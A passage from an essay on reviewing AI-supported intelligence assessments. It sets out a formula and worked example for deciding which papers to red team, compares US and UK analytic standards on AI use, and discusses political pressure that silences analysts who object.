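These preferences are sensible, but they would not have prevented either of the 2026 cases. One involved identifying a building and the other a ship's cargo, and identification is the task for which the officials were most comfortable using AI. Corroboration can also fail if a human analyst's note rests on a summary from the same model, because the minister then has one source but thinks there are two. The study is also nearly three years old and relies mostly on what people said in interviews and a simulation, which may differ from what they do in the first hours of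 a war.

Hughes and colleagues proposed basic training for decision-makers and an optional short expert briefing immediately before any high-stakes meeting that depends on AI-enriched intelligence. They also wanted every paper to be readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request. The briefing is the most promising of these ideas for a red team because it gives an outsider a fixed place on the agenda, although it comes late and can be skipped.

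"We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," CIA director John Ratcliffe said in remarks that DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*. His concern has some merit. Hughes and colleagues also warn that an agency that refuses to use AI may miss important patterns, and software that compared old and new satellite images might have spotted the school.

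But correcting course works only for mistakes that someone notices and can still undo. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, because a military that doesn't assess its results can't know whether its tools are helping. An agency that wants to move fast therefore needs to do more to review its decisions afterwards, and to review the irreversible ones more closely before it makes them.

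### Choosing what to review

No office can red team every paper, so it needs a rule. A simple estimate of what a review is worth is

value = *p* × *h* × *u* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that a key judgment is wrong, *h* is the share of such errors the review would catch, *u* is the chance that the decision-maker acts on a correct objection in time, and *L* is the loss that nobody could undo later. High stakes and irreversible decisions raise *L*. Novelty raises *p*, because there are fewer past cases to learn from.

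Suppose a ministry has five AI-supported papers to review this week and 16 reviewer hours. For each paper, it scores the loss from a mistake out of 100. All the figures are guesses, because a ministry usually can't do better.

| Decision the paper supports | Loss if wrong | Share nobody can undo | Chance of error | Expected permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send frigates to the port | 100 | 90% | 40% | 36 |
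| Sign a ten-year radar contract | 60 | 70% | 20% | 8.4 |
| Suspend aid to a neighbour | 40 | 50% | 30% | 6 |
| Stock relief supplies for a ceasefire | 30 | 30% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Publish a weekly trade summary | 5 | 10% | 10% | 0.05 |

A two-hour check, in which someone opens the main sources and reruns the question in neutral wording, catches 30% of errors, and a full ten-hour review catches 60%. If the ministry acts on every correct objection, it prevents the most expected loss, about 27 points, by giving the frigates paper a full review and each of the next three papers a short check. Giving the radar contract the full review and the frigates paper a short check would prevent only about 18 points.

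The answer changes if the frigates sail in six hours, because a ten-hour review would arrive too late. Its *u* would be zero, so it would prevent nothing, however good it is. The two-hour check would still prevent 10.8 points.

The formula leaves out the harm false alarms can do when delay is dangerous. It also depends on someone judging novelty correctly, which can go wrong. At Minab, a fixed building on file for years would have looked like the most routine item on the list. If a decision could kill people, the paper behind it should be reviewed even if its subject is familiar, and the reviewer should first check the date of the newest evidence. The ministry should also check a few low-scoring papers at random, since authors have an incentive to describe their own work as routine.

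### What the official standards require

In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 contains ODNI's 2015 analytic standards. Its nine tradecraft standards include the 2004 reform law's points about sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives. Analysts must also describe their data and methods, make the paper relevant to its reader, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgments, aim for accuracy, and use visual material where it helps.

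The 2015 text does not mention AI authorship. Its duty to describe methods arguably covers it, because a model that searches, weighs and drafts is part of the method. But an analyst who thinks of a chatbot as a word processor could leave it out in good faith. It would be better to explicitly require analysts to mark what a model produced and keep the prompts.

The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a British office, sets the Common Analytical Standards for analysts across government. One of the principles is comprehensive coverage, which Hughes and colleagues read as a reason to use AI, since people cannot get through all the available material. The team that produces an assessment remains responsible for judging the system's accuracy and error rates. The CETaS study recommended that the office write guidance on how to describe uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence and when an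 assessment should disclose the use of AI, which suggests that the standards did not settle these points in early 2024.

Both countries assign probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55–80% in the American directive and 55–75% on the British scale. Neither scale includes the word "will", so a reviewer with no naval knowledge can send back the claim that a rival "will" blockade a port.

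### Pressure on people who object

Standards do little good if analysts are afraid to apply them. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that a campaign of firings and withdrawn security clearances is teaching American intelligence officers that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent.

According to Cohen's report on Minab, the Defense Intelligence Agency found in 2025 that, contrary to what President Trump had said, American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had not "obliterated" the programme. The assessment angered the White House and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. As of early July, commanders had not asked the agency for the same kind of in-depth review of the school strike, although sources told Cohen that one almost always follows a notable strike. One source said that senior leaders did not want a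 repeat of the previous year.

A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that the independent Pentagon investigation was meant to replace the DIA's review and that the two could not run at the same time. The official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. One of Cohen's sources disputes that the two reviews were incompatible. The official's account is possible, but it does not explain why Centcom restricted the interview findings to a handful of officers while commanders were still choosing targets.

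The administration's broader answer is that it is removing politics from intelligence. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council after the council contradicted the administration's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Her office said it aimed to end the "weaponization and politicization" of the intelligence agencies. Outsiders can't easily tell the motive from the dismissals alone. Whatever it was, an analyst deciding whether to sign an unwelcome finding will consider what happened to the last people who did.

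Fear also makes silence harder to interpret. It leaves more wrong judgments unchallenged, as a limit on the number of objections does, but frightened reviewers will not list the objections they held back. A minister who sees fewer objections could easily conclude that the papers had improved.
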